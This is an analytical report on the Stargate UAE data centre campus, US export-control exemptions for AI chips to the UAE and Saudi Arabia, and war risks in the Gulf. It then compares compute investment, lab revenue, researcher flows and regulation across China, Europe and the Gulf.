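| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | Subsidiaries count too |

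The law firm Skadden gives G42's deadline as 10 April. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), the firm points out that the buyer and every end user of the chips must be on the list. Anthropic and Emirati start-ups are not on it, though any company can ask the department to add it to the list. It is less clear whether a company that only rents chips counts as an end user, because US export law has long not treated renting computing power as an export.

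According to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*, approval does not override the separate rules about dangerous uses and users. The November 2026 rule on remote access probably applies too, so chips going to Emirati data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale would need a licence.

### What the UAE agreed to

The exemptions build on a May 2025 agreement between the two governments. The agreement reportedly allows the UAE to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, of which 20% may go to G42. At 2.5 H100e per chip, the full quota is 1.25 million H100e a year, or 85% of Colossus 2's capacity. G42's share is 250,000 H100e, slightly less than a frontier training run requires. Eastland and King report in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the July rule itself sets no limit on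 the number of chips.

In return, the UAE promised to invest as much in American AI data centres as it spends on those at home. Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE* describes this as part of a wider Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Reuters puts the cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion. The same amount would build and equip about 790 megawatts in America, at the cost per megawatt implied by Epoch AI's site estimates. The agreement could therefore add nearly as much capacity there as in Abu Dhabi.

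The UAE also accepted security conditions. According to The Straits Times, the country agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to check who uses the computers. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in 2025 that the campus's computing would be reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

The first licences, issued in autumn 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Middle East AI News' *US approves billions in Nvidia UAE sales*. Washington had delayed the licences for months while the two sides settled the Emirati investments, and Nvidia's chief executive complained about the delay. None of the chips were for G42. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports that American companies with data centres in the UAE would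 operate all of them. G42 and Humain received their own approvals in November.

| Stage | Date | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported UAE quota, per year | May 2025 | 500,000 | 1.25 million |
| Licences for American companies in the UAE | autumn 2025 | several billion dollars' worth | not public |
| Approval for G42 | November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 88,000 |
| Approval for Humain | November 2025 | up to 35,000 | 88,000 |
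| First delivery to the UAE | May 2026 | not public | not public |
| Exemption for listed companies in the UAE | July 2026 | no limit | no limit |

The evidence for the May delivery is a statement by the UAE's ambassador in Washington, who didn't say how many chips were delivered. Builders didn't finish the first Stargate buildings until December, so those chips probably went to another data centre or into storage.

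G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts into use. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 by then would use only about 70 megawatts. The rest would have to run on chips licensed to American companies, such as Oracle, or bought since the July exemption. G42's annual share of the quota, 100,000 chips, would use almost exactly 200 megawatts.

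### Who does what at Stargate UAE

| Role | Company | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the site | Khazna, part of G42 | confirmed |
| Owns the chips | G42 | Epoch AI's best guess |
| Operates the computers | OpenAI and Oracle | announced in 2025 |
| Uses them | OpenAI | announced, share not public |
| Supplies chips and network equipment | Nvidia and Cisco | announced |

Ownership of the chips is the least certain detail about the site. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns them, but also notes reports that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 a year for the site. If Oracle bought some of them under the licences for American companies, part of the site's computing capacity would be American-owned, though located in the UAE.

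If G42 rents all its chips at the site to OpenAI, Emirati labs will get no computing time on a frontier-scale cluster that an Emirati company owns. The UAE does get access to OpenAI's products, but as a customer for models that someone else trains. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promises to make ChatGPT available nationwide and to help the government use its tools in health care, energy and education. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, says the full gigawatt could connect every government agency and business in the country to the most advanced models.

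G42 could use its other computers for its own work. It says it has supercomputers in Abu Dhabi, France and several American states. Chips inside the United States need no export licence, but they are even more clearly under American control.

Other American companies may join the campus. In October 2025 G42 was in advanced talks with Google, Microsoft, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). OpenAI's commitment looks less certain than it did then. Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues report in *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war* that OpenAI has pulled back from other foreign Stargate sites and that the campus has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE.

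### G42's April deadline

G42 has spent two years loosening its ties to China and accepting American supervision, as TNW describes in *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. In 2024 G42 removed its Huawei equipment, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion, took a board seat and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. By February 2026 G42 was building a system to let US officials check whether anyone is using its Emirati clusters in violation of export rules.

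G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by TNW. Another option is to form a new company based in the United States. G42 doesn't comment on confidential discussions and has announced no decision.

If the deadline passed without a change, G42 would have to apply to the Commerce Department to keep its approval. The chips it already had would keep running, so a lapse would hurt the later phases much more than the first, and G42 has good reason to buy as many chips as it can before April. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, could partly replace G42 as a buyer. MGX isn't exempt, but the department says it intends to look favourably on licence applications involving the fund.

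A sale would solve G42's licensing problem, but the Emiratis would lose control. The chips' majority owner would then be American, like the campus's operators and users, and the UAE would mainly provide land, electricity and money.

### Humain and its American partners

Saudi Arabia received no exemption in July, so American officials can still decide how many chips each Saudi buyer gets. Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity. It aims for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, according to the Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*.

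Humain develops its own sites and buys chips under its own licence. Among its American partners, Nvidia supplies chips, AMD and Cisco are in a joint venture with it, and Amazon will make up to 50 megawatts available in Saudi Arabia's first "AI Zone" by 2028. Microsoft planned to open its own Saudi cloud region to customers in November 2026. Microsoft decides what runs on its site, while Humain decides what runs on the chips it buys and operates, within the terms of its licence.

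Humain wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, Fattah and colleagues report. At $38 million per megawatt, that would pay for about 66 megawatts. This is roughly enough to house the 35,000 approved chips, but less than 4% of the 2030 target. Humain can borrow more against that money, but it would also need many more licences.

### Who could stop the machines

Several governments and companies could interrupt work at Stargate UAE. The table follows from the roles above and assumes that G42 owns the chips.

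| Who | How | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Ends the exemption or bans American companies from serving the site | No new chips; loss of American operators, repairs and software updates |
| OpenAI | Deletes its models from the site and stops sending work | Chips keep running but need another user |
| Oracle | Withdraws its staff or blocks access | Work stops until another operator takes over |
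| G42 | Ends the contract or closes the buildings | OpenAI loses the capacity |
| UAE government | Cuts the electricity, changes the law or seizes the site | Everything stops |

The US government issued the July exemption without asking for public comment, and the rule took effect the same day. A later administration could use the same legal power to withdraw the exemption just as fast, but doing so wouldn't switch off any chips. Jacob Helberg, the US official who described G42's monitoring system to Congress, presented it as a way to see who is using the clusters. Washington would still have to rely on American companies to block a user.

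The UAE can stop the machines more easily than it can take them over. If it seized the site, OpenAI could delete its models remotely, leaving Emirati engineers with about 250,000 H100e to run or train their own models. The cluster would still be valuable, but they would have to maintain it without Nvidia's help and could expect no more American chips. Because the UAE wants 5 gigawatts, it has little reason to seize the first 200 megawatts.

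### Could China get the chips or the computing?

Critics of the July exemption worry most that China could gain access to the chips, either through smugglers taking them out of the UAE or through a Chinese company using them over a network. Chris McGuire, the former US official who also opposed chip sales to China, called the UAE "a backdoor for China". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the commerce secretary and the head of the export bureau to explain the decision to the Senate.

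Smuggling from the Abu Dhabi campus itself would be difficult. The first phase needs about 100,000 chips, which would fill some 1,400 of Nvidia's standard racks, and the operator would notice a missing rack. The smugglers in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases allegedly used companies that nobody was watching closely. The UAE's many smaller data centres are a more likely source, but owners who are not on the approved list still need a licence.

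Remote use is harder to detect because no chips leave the data centre. A Chinese developer could rent computing through a front company in a third country, and G42's monitoring system would help only if it could identify the real customer. The US government defends its decision partly by citing Emirati export controls and the American export officer stationed in the UAE.

Critics also question the motives behind the policy. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee published a report on a deal made four days before Donald Trump's inauguration, in which investors linked to the UAE put half a billion dollars into World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. The report lists at least ten later policy decisions that benefited the UAE, including access to chips. Helberg denied a connection and said the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that no one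 has made a finding of improper conduct.

### Could someone steal OpenAI's models?

To serve users from data centres in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to store its models' weights there. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up one terabyte and fits on a single portable drive. People with access to the machines, including local technicians and anyone who can pressure them, have the best opportunity to steal it.

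Operators can encrypt the weights and limit how much data leaves the site. Such limits slow a thief down but may not be enough by themselves. If the site writes 10 million tokens a second at four bytes each, its legitimate traffic is 40 megabytes a second. A thief who hid stolen data in an extra 10% would need about three days to copy the whole model. OpenAI could avoid much of the risk by keeping its newest models in the United States and serving only older ones from the Gulf, but that would make the site less useful.

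The same risk exists in any country, including the United States, but Abu Dhabi is unusual in how much power one family has over the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan controls G42, and he is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If Emirati intelligence wanted access, OpenAI could hardly expect the building's owner to resist.

OpenAI doesn't depend heavily on the site yet, though the full gigawatt would matter much more. The first phase equals about 15% of the computing capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and less than 4% of what forecasts implied it would have at the end of 2026.

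### The case for supplying the Gulf

Supporters argue that the Gulf states will build AI data centres in any case, and that the United States should ensure they use American technology. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, made this case in January, according to a statement by G42. He called the UAE a critical partner because it can deliver gigawatts of power. Amos Hochstein, an energy envoy under Biden, said "I’d rather work with the UAE than with Spain", because Spain has used Huawei equipment in its intelligence systems. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, also praised the exemption, though his company sells chips to G42.

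The argument for keeping the UAE away from Huawei is stronger in the long run than in 2026. Huawei is short of memory chips and can't fill its orders at home, so it could hardly equip a campus in Abu Dhabi this year. But data centres last for decades, and a country that had written its software and trained its staff for Huawei's chips would be slow to switch.

Supporters also say the Gulf adds capacity quickly. It does if American sites are waiting for electricity, because chips sent to Abu Dhabi can then be used sooner than they would be at home. But McGuire argues that the shortage is of chips, in which case each one sent abroad leaves one fewer for American sites and total capacity does not grow. The full UAE quota would take about 8% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Nvidia will ship in 2026. American labs would still use most of the chips in the quota, because 80% of it is for American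 companies and OpenAI is the main user of G42's site.

Stargate UAE hasn't been especially fast so far. The first chips arrived a year after the agreement, and the first buildings took longer to finish than comparable American ones. Epoch AI cites Amelia Michael, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, who finds that power costs more in the UAE than in the United States and that the UAE has a limited local workforce.

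### What the war did

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran at the end of February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Within days it had hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). A third, in Bahrain, was damaged in March. These were ordinary cloud data centres, not AI sites, but the attacks disrupted Amazon's services for months.

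| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Attacks damage three Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain |
| April | Iran's armed forces name Stargate UAE as a possible target |
| May | The first chips under the US agreement reach the UAE |
| July | Satellite images show damage to two Amazon data centres in Bahrain |
| September | Reuters reports that the UAE is revising its plan for the 5-gigawatt campus |
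| December | Builders finish the first two Stargate buildings |

Iran justifies the attacks by pointing to American support for AI in the Gulf, according to Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry*. After the July strikes, a spokesman for Iran's Revolutionary Guard called the target "a major information-processing asset of the enemy". The partnership that gives the UAE access to American chips has also made its data centres targets. Stargate UAE is especially exposed because it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

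However, the war made chips easier for the UAE to get. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) announced the July exemption and gave Emirati support for the American war effort as one of the reasons.

Emirati officials are now considering ways to protect the campus, including interceptors for drones and missiles, blast-resistant concrete, spare power and cooling systems, and underground halls. They may put the most sensitive computers, such as those handling military data, inside mountains. Fattah and colleagues quote a security company's estimate that walls and server protection add 5–7% to the cost of a data centre. For Stargate UAE that would be roughly $1.5–2.1 billion, which its owners can afford. Air defences and underground construction would cost more. Spreading the later phases over several sites would limit the damage from any one attack.

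The damage may be worse than official statements suggest. According to DW, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the effects of Iranian drone strikes. G42's assurance that the campus is progressing as planned fits the construction news from December, but it isn't good evidence about the risk of future attacks.

### Power, shipping and cables

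The war has also raised costs. Consumer gas prices in the UAE rose 30% in April, according to TNW. Consumer prices don't show what a state utility would charge a large data centre, and even a 30% rise in the price of power would hardly change the cost of computing, since power is a small part of it.

Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped when the war began. An April ceasefire was supposed to reopen it, but in July ChinaTalk's *WarTalk* described the number of ships passing through as still in single digits. By then the Houthis in Yemen had also announced a blockade of Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea. AI chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air, and the first delivery to the UAE arrived while Hormuz was largely closed. Transformers, generators and chillers are much heavier, so a long closure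 is more likely to delay the construction of new data centres than the delivery of chips.

Undersea cables are also vulnerable because many of those linking the Gulf to Europe and Asia run through the same two straits. If enough of them were cut, Stargate UAE could keep training a model but would have trouble serving users abroad.

### Investors and Epoch AI's forecast

The Middle East Institute argues that Iran wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf's AI projects and failed. Local investors do seem undeterred, but an adviser to data centre operators told Fattah and colleagues that some foreign investors were waiting while others carried on almost as before. Winston Ma, a professor at New York University, warned that without long-term commitments from large American cloud companies, the projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

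Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) asked in April what would happen to AI worldwide if Hormuz stayed closed for many more months. It concluded that a long crisis probably wouldn't derail the expansion of computing capacity, for these reasons:

1. The closure cut off 20% of the world's liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. American prices stayed stable, because the country produces more gas than it uses and its export terminals were already full.
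2. TSMC spends about $3 billion a year on electricity, less than 3% of its revenue, so it could afford even a doubling of the price.
3. The Gulf supplies about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling, but chipmakers can outbid most other buyers.
4. Powering an H100 costs about $1,000 a year, while renting it out brings in over $15,000. Higher energy prices would therefore not shut existing data centres, though they could make some planned ones in Europe and Asia unprofitable.

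The long crisis that Epoch AI described has largely happened, so its risk ratings can be compared with later events:

| Part of the AI supply chain | Risk rating in April | Evidence since then |
|---|---|---|
| Chip factories in Asia | low | Nvidia is on course to ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 |
| US data centres | low | Colossus 2 has grown to about 1.5 million H100e |
| Data centres in Europe and the rest of Asia | medium | Johor's capacity grew 24% in the first half of the year |
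| Gulf data centres | medium to high | More attacks, and a revised plan for the UAE campus |
| Investment from the Gulf | high | MGX raised $49 billion for AI deals in July |

The main forecast has held up well. Worldwide capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, so the war did not stop rapid growth. Growth might have been faster without the war, particularly in Europe.

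Epoch AI seems to have overestimated how much lost oil income and greater caution would reduce Gulf investment in AI. In November, Gulf funds were discussing a share in a new OpenAI financing round of $20–30 billion, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Sovereign wealth funds can draw on savings for some time after oil income falls, but a longer closure could still reduce their investments.

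## Money, customers, researchers and rules

One gigawatt of AI computing costs about $38 billion to build, and a lab that uses all of it must pay roughly $10 billion a year. ByteDance, Alibaba and the largest Gulf funds could afford that, but Mistral, which expects to reach about $1 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, could not. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Money and experienced researchers seem to affect where labs can grow more than regulation does.

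### What a lab pays for a gigawatt

Epoch AI estimates that the full gigawatt at Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion and hold about 2 million H100e. A lab that rents a whole site like this has to cover the owner's costs, which are roughly as follows:

1. Chips and other equipment make up most of the price and last about five years. Spreading the whole $37.9 billion over five years gives $7.6 billion a year.
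2. On average, the owner still owes half the price. At 8% interest, that adds about $1.5 billion a year.
3. Electricity adds $0.35–0.8 billion, at the prices used earlier for cheap and average sites.

The total is between $9 billion and $10 billion a year, before repairs, staff and the owner's profit. Anthropic was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If it was using about 4 gigawatts by then, it was paying about $10 billion a year per gigawatt, which is in the same range.

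### Investment in 2026

American companies are spending far more than anyone else. Amazon expects to invest $220 billion in 2026, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion, according to company guidance collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft lowered its figure by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering capacity.

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that companies in China will invest 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure this year, twice as much as in 2025. ByteDance accounts for the largest part of the increase. Rhodium puts American data centre investment at about $800 billion, nearly six times as much.

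| Investors | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft | $720–740 billion | all capital spending in 2026 |
| Chinese companies | $139 billion | AI infrastructure in 2026 |
| MGX (UAE) | $49 billion | money raised in July for AI deals worldwide |
| Mistral (France) | $4.6 billion | current data centre projects, over several years |

Only the first two rows are annual budgets, and the American one includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. The last two rows are examples, not regional totals. Much of MGX's money may go to American companies, and American cloud companies pay for much of what Europe builds.

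Chinese companies' spending has depended on access to chips as well as money. Rhodium reports that Tencent's investment fell in 2025 because the company had trouble getting AI chips. At $30,000 each, the 879,000 chips that Washington approved for China would cost about $26 billion. That is less than a fifth of this year's Chinese budget, so the buyers could probably have paid for all of them.

But that budget is already straining the companies' finances. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over after investment in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. The spare cash of the five largest American cloud companies also fell, from $191 billion in 2025 to $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They covered the difference by borrowing $163 billion in six months, mostly through bonds. Chinese AI companies have so far relied on share sales and bank loans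 rather than bonds, so a fall in share prices would hurt them more.

### Who could afford a gigawatt?

The table compares what companies outside the United States have, or could raise, with the $37.9 billion price of Stargate UAE.

| Company | Source of money | Amount | Share of one gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | profit, first half of 2026 | about $20 billion | 53% |
| Alibaba | capital spending, April–June 2026 | $10.1 billion | 27% |
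| DeepSeek | selling a tenth of its shares (hypothetical) | $7.4 billion | 20% |
| Mistral | share sale, September 2026 | $3.5 billion | 9% |
| Humain | first sum it wants to raise | $2.5 billion | 7% |
| G42 | not public | | |

ByteDance is in the strongest position. Its revenue was $120 billion in the first half of the year, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, although AI spending reduced its profit. Alibaba is already investing about the cost of Stargate UAE each year, but Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's quarterly profit fell by 75% while its investment rose by 75%. The company then sold $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for AI.

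DeepSeek has little revenue but a very high valuation. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts the valuation at $74 billion and reports that DeepSeek is preparing to list in Shanghai. The company's planned one-gigawatt data center in Ulanqab could cost less than one in Abu Dhabi. If it used 560,000 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, the chips would cost about $11 billion but provide only a seventh as much computing capacity as Stargate UAE.

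G42 doesn't publish accounts that would allow the same comparison, but its own revenue may matter little. At its site, the Emirati state can supply land and power, MGX can invest, and OpenAI can pay rent. Humain also has state backing, from the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, so neither company needs to earn $10 billion a year from its own models to own a large data centre.

### Private and state investors in China

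China received 48% of the world's AI equity investment in 2017, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Venture capital for Chinese AI companies peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021 and was about $10.5 billion in 2025, as PitchBook's *Where Capital Is Flowing in China’s AI Market* (2026) shows.

Funding then recovered quickly. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Anthropic alone had raised around $100 billion by early September.

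The Chinese state can invest when private investors will not. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China* finds that government venture funds put $912 billion into AI and other strategic industries over a decade. The funds invest across the country, including in poorer regions, while private venture capital goes mainly to the rich coast. State investors also prefer hardware. They and the mostly state-owned banks provide over 60% of investment in chips and servers, whereas state funds provide about 25% of direct investment in the AI sector as a whole.

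Rhodium expects state money to go mostly to chips, but DeepSeek may be an exception. The Wire China (2026) reported in June that China's national AI fund was completing talks to invest in DeepSeek, and Caixin Global (2026) reported that the national chip fund had been invited to take part. A Caixin story republished by Global Neighbours said foreign investors could not take part.

### How Chinese labs earn money

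Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The figures for each company, which are recent revenue scaled up to a full year, come from 张's account of Epoch AI's research, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
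| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

Rhodium's estimate for DeepSeek is only $500 million, but this hardly changes the total. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba affect it more, because they mainly cover sales of access to models. Alibaba's revenue from all AI-related products was $1.8 billion in one quarter. If that figure were used instead, the Chinese total would be about $16 billion, or 15% of the American total.

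Epoch AI divides the revenue into five streams.

**Consumer apps** have many users but few who pay. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users and DeepSeek's app 130 million. About 6% of the people who used MiniMax's apps in the first nine months of 2025 paid for them. About 5% of ChatGPT's users pay, but its standard subscription costs $20 a month, compared with 79 yuan ($12) for Zhipu's. MiniMax's gross margin on its apps, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing them, was only 4.7%.

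Developers pay by the token for **access to models** on a lab's servers. Chinese labs usually also publish their models' weights, so other companies can run the same models and charge less. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 Flash on 26 August 2026 and offered it at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies serve models. Twenty-six competitors were serving the model there by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices than Zhipu's. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic fell from 88% to 22%. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

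**Custom systems for companies and governments** earn more profit per sale, but each one takes staff to install and maintain. They provided 74% of Zhipu's revenue in 2025, at a gross margin of about 49%. Zhipu has since moved away from them, and their share fell to 13.5% in the first half of 2026.

**Licence fees** could recover some of the money that labs lose by publishing weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires companies that sell access to the model and earn over $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot is reportedly seeking up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google make from K3. It may have trouble enforcing the licence, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers model weights.

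**Indirect revenue** from AI goes mostly to the large technology companies. AI has made short video dramas much cheaper to produce, and about 128,000 came out in China in the first quarter of 2026, nearly four times as many as in all of 2025. Their producers buy advertisements from ByteDance. Alibaba earns more from its cloud when customers run open models on it, including models trained by other companies.

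A shortage of chips can also hold down revenue, because a lab can't sell answers it can't generate. But the shortage doesn't explain a tenfold gap in revenue, because OpenAI and Anthropic had about as much computing capacity as all Chinese companies together at the end of 2025. Low prices, free users and competitors who serve the same models probably explain much of the rest.

Rhodium puts DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot's at 50 times, compared with 21 times for Anthropic. The two Chinese labs can therefore raise large sums by selling small stakes, but only while investors expect their revenue to grow very fast.

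### Mistral's money and Large 4

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung led the round, and an EU-backed fund was among the main investors. The €3 billion would pay for about a month of Anthropic's computing.

Mistral's finance chief told Howcroft and Landauro of Reuters that the company was on track for annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of the year. That is about what Moonshot earns. Euronews (2026) reports that Mistral is also spending €4 billion on data centres near Paris and in Sweden. Microsoft has agreed to spend billions on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, which helps Mistral build but presumably gives Microsoft a claim on part of the capacity.

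In October Mistral released a preview of Large 4, a model with a trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active for each token. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. The chips equal about 9,500 H100e, three times the capacity of the 3,000 H200s it used for Large 3. Training took roughly two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

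At the speed assumed in the first section, such a cluster would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. If Mistral used 35 trillion tokens, as Meituan did for LongCat-2.0, pre-training would have taken about half that many operations. Both figures are of the same order of magnitude as the estimate for Kimi K3 and are at most a twenty-fifth of Grok 4's total.

The results are good for a run of that size. Mistral reports that the improved version released later in October scored 48% on an independent index of coding ability, about the same as Zhipu's GLM-5.3. In blind code comparisons that Mistral published, graders preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese models, but they preferred Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

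In August, *Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?* attributed Mistral's falling behind to a lack of computing power and funding. But Mistral's Large 4 model suggests that a European lab can catch up with the best open models on a modest budget. Its training cluster would cost about $300 million, based on Epoch AI's figure for cost per megawatt and assuming chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2.

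Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, says the new funding will give the company computing capacity "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to The French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Raises €3 Billion at €21 Billion Valuation* (2026). By the same method, €4 billion would buy about 145,000 H100e. That is probably comparable with an independent lab such as Moonshot, but not with ByteDance, which planned 90,000 H100e in a single Malaysian project. Mistral also started selling access to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in August, so customers evidently wanted something its own models didn't yet offer.

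### Models from the Gulf

Gulf institutes trained large models before most of the current building boom. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023. It trained the model on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth to two fifths of the estimates for Large 4.

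Later Gulf models relied more on other developers' work or were much smaller. In 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights that they built on Alibaba's Qwen. Humain's chatbot launched that year using ALLaM, an Arabic model with 34 billion weights. Training a model of that size, even on 10 trillion tokens, would take only about 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

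The 35,000 chips approved for Humain would be more than enough for a training run like Large 4's, and so would G42's chips, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why neither company has a model of that quality. They may lack experienced staff or see more profit in renting out the chips. Humain has announced a collaboration with Mistral, which could give it access to European expertise.

### Where researchers train and work

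China trains more leading AI researchers than any other country, but the United States employs more. MacroPolo, a former think tank in Chicago, studied researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Of the top fifth of researchers, 47% had their first degree from China, up from 29% in 2019. American institutions employed 42% and Chinese ones 28%, compared with 59% and 11% in 2019.

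Those figures are old, and many of the best researchers at private labs no longer publish at conferences. But later evidence about DeepSeek supports the same conclusion. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. A Chinese lab can evidently reach the frontier without recruiting from America. Recorded Future expects the United States to keep a shrinking advantage in attracting talent.

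Chinese labs now have to compete with each other for staff. DeepSeek held its first outside funding round partly to give employees shares, because rivals that had gone public could offer them.

Europe's problem is mainly that its researchers work for American companies. Silicon Continent observes that a large majority of leading research happens in San Francisco and a much smaller share in London, because researchers benefit from being near others with good ideas. Foreign labs can also train people who later start European ones, as Google DeepMind and Meta did with Mistral's founders. But American labs have offices in London, Paris and Zurich, so researchers can join one without leaving Europe.

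The Gulf states have to recruit most of their experienced researchers abroad. The university in Abu Dhabi hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon University in Pennsylvania. High salaries and plentiful chips can attract them, but someone who moves to Abu Dhabi gives up the choice of employers that San Francisco offers.

### Does EU regulation keep labs away?

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. They must test the models for serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. Companies have complained about the burden, and in July 2025 European executives including Mensch asked the EU to postpone parts of the law for two years.

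However, the Act applies to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A lab that moves to California still has to comply unless it gives up its European customers. Mistral trained Large 4 in Europe, although the model is probably above the threshold.

The United Kingdom is a rough comparison. The Act doesn't apply to British labs that serve only customers outside the EU, and London has many leading researchers, yet its best-known lab belongs to Google. That suggests capital and buyers matter more than the Act. Copyright law may affect where labs train more than the Act does. European rights holders can forbid commercial companies to mine their work, while American developers rely on a broader defence of fair use. But there is little direct evidence that any leading lab chose its location for this reason.

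### Do Chinese rules slow labs down?

Chinese developers must register public chatbots with the authorities and show that the chatbots' answers meet the state's content rules. Recorded Future judged in 2025 that regulation probably delays products for the public and makes them less capable, but is unlikely to hold back frontier research. The main rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public.

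Doubao has 380 million users, so the rules don't prevent a product from becoming popular. They may even help Chinese companies at home, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China. The rules are more likely to hurt Chinese companies abroad, where some customers distrust censored models or worry about Chinese access to their data. China's large cloud companies get 90–95% of their revenue at home, according to Goldman Sachs, cited by Bamboo Works, but they had reasons to focus on the domestic market long before chatbots.

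### Do fast permits help the Gulf?

The UAE gave permission for Stargate UAE quickly. Site work began in June 2025, less than a month after the UAE and US governments announced the campus. In much of Europe, a developer would wait longer than that for a grid connection.

The advantage shrank once construction began, because the first phase took more than twice as long to build as the first part of Colossus 2, and the chips still needed American export licences.

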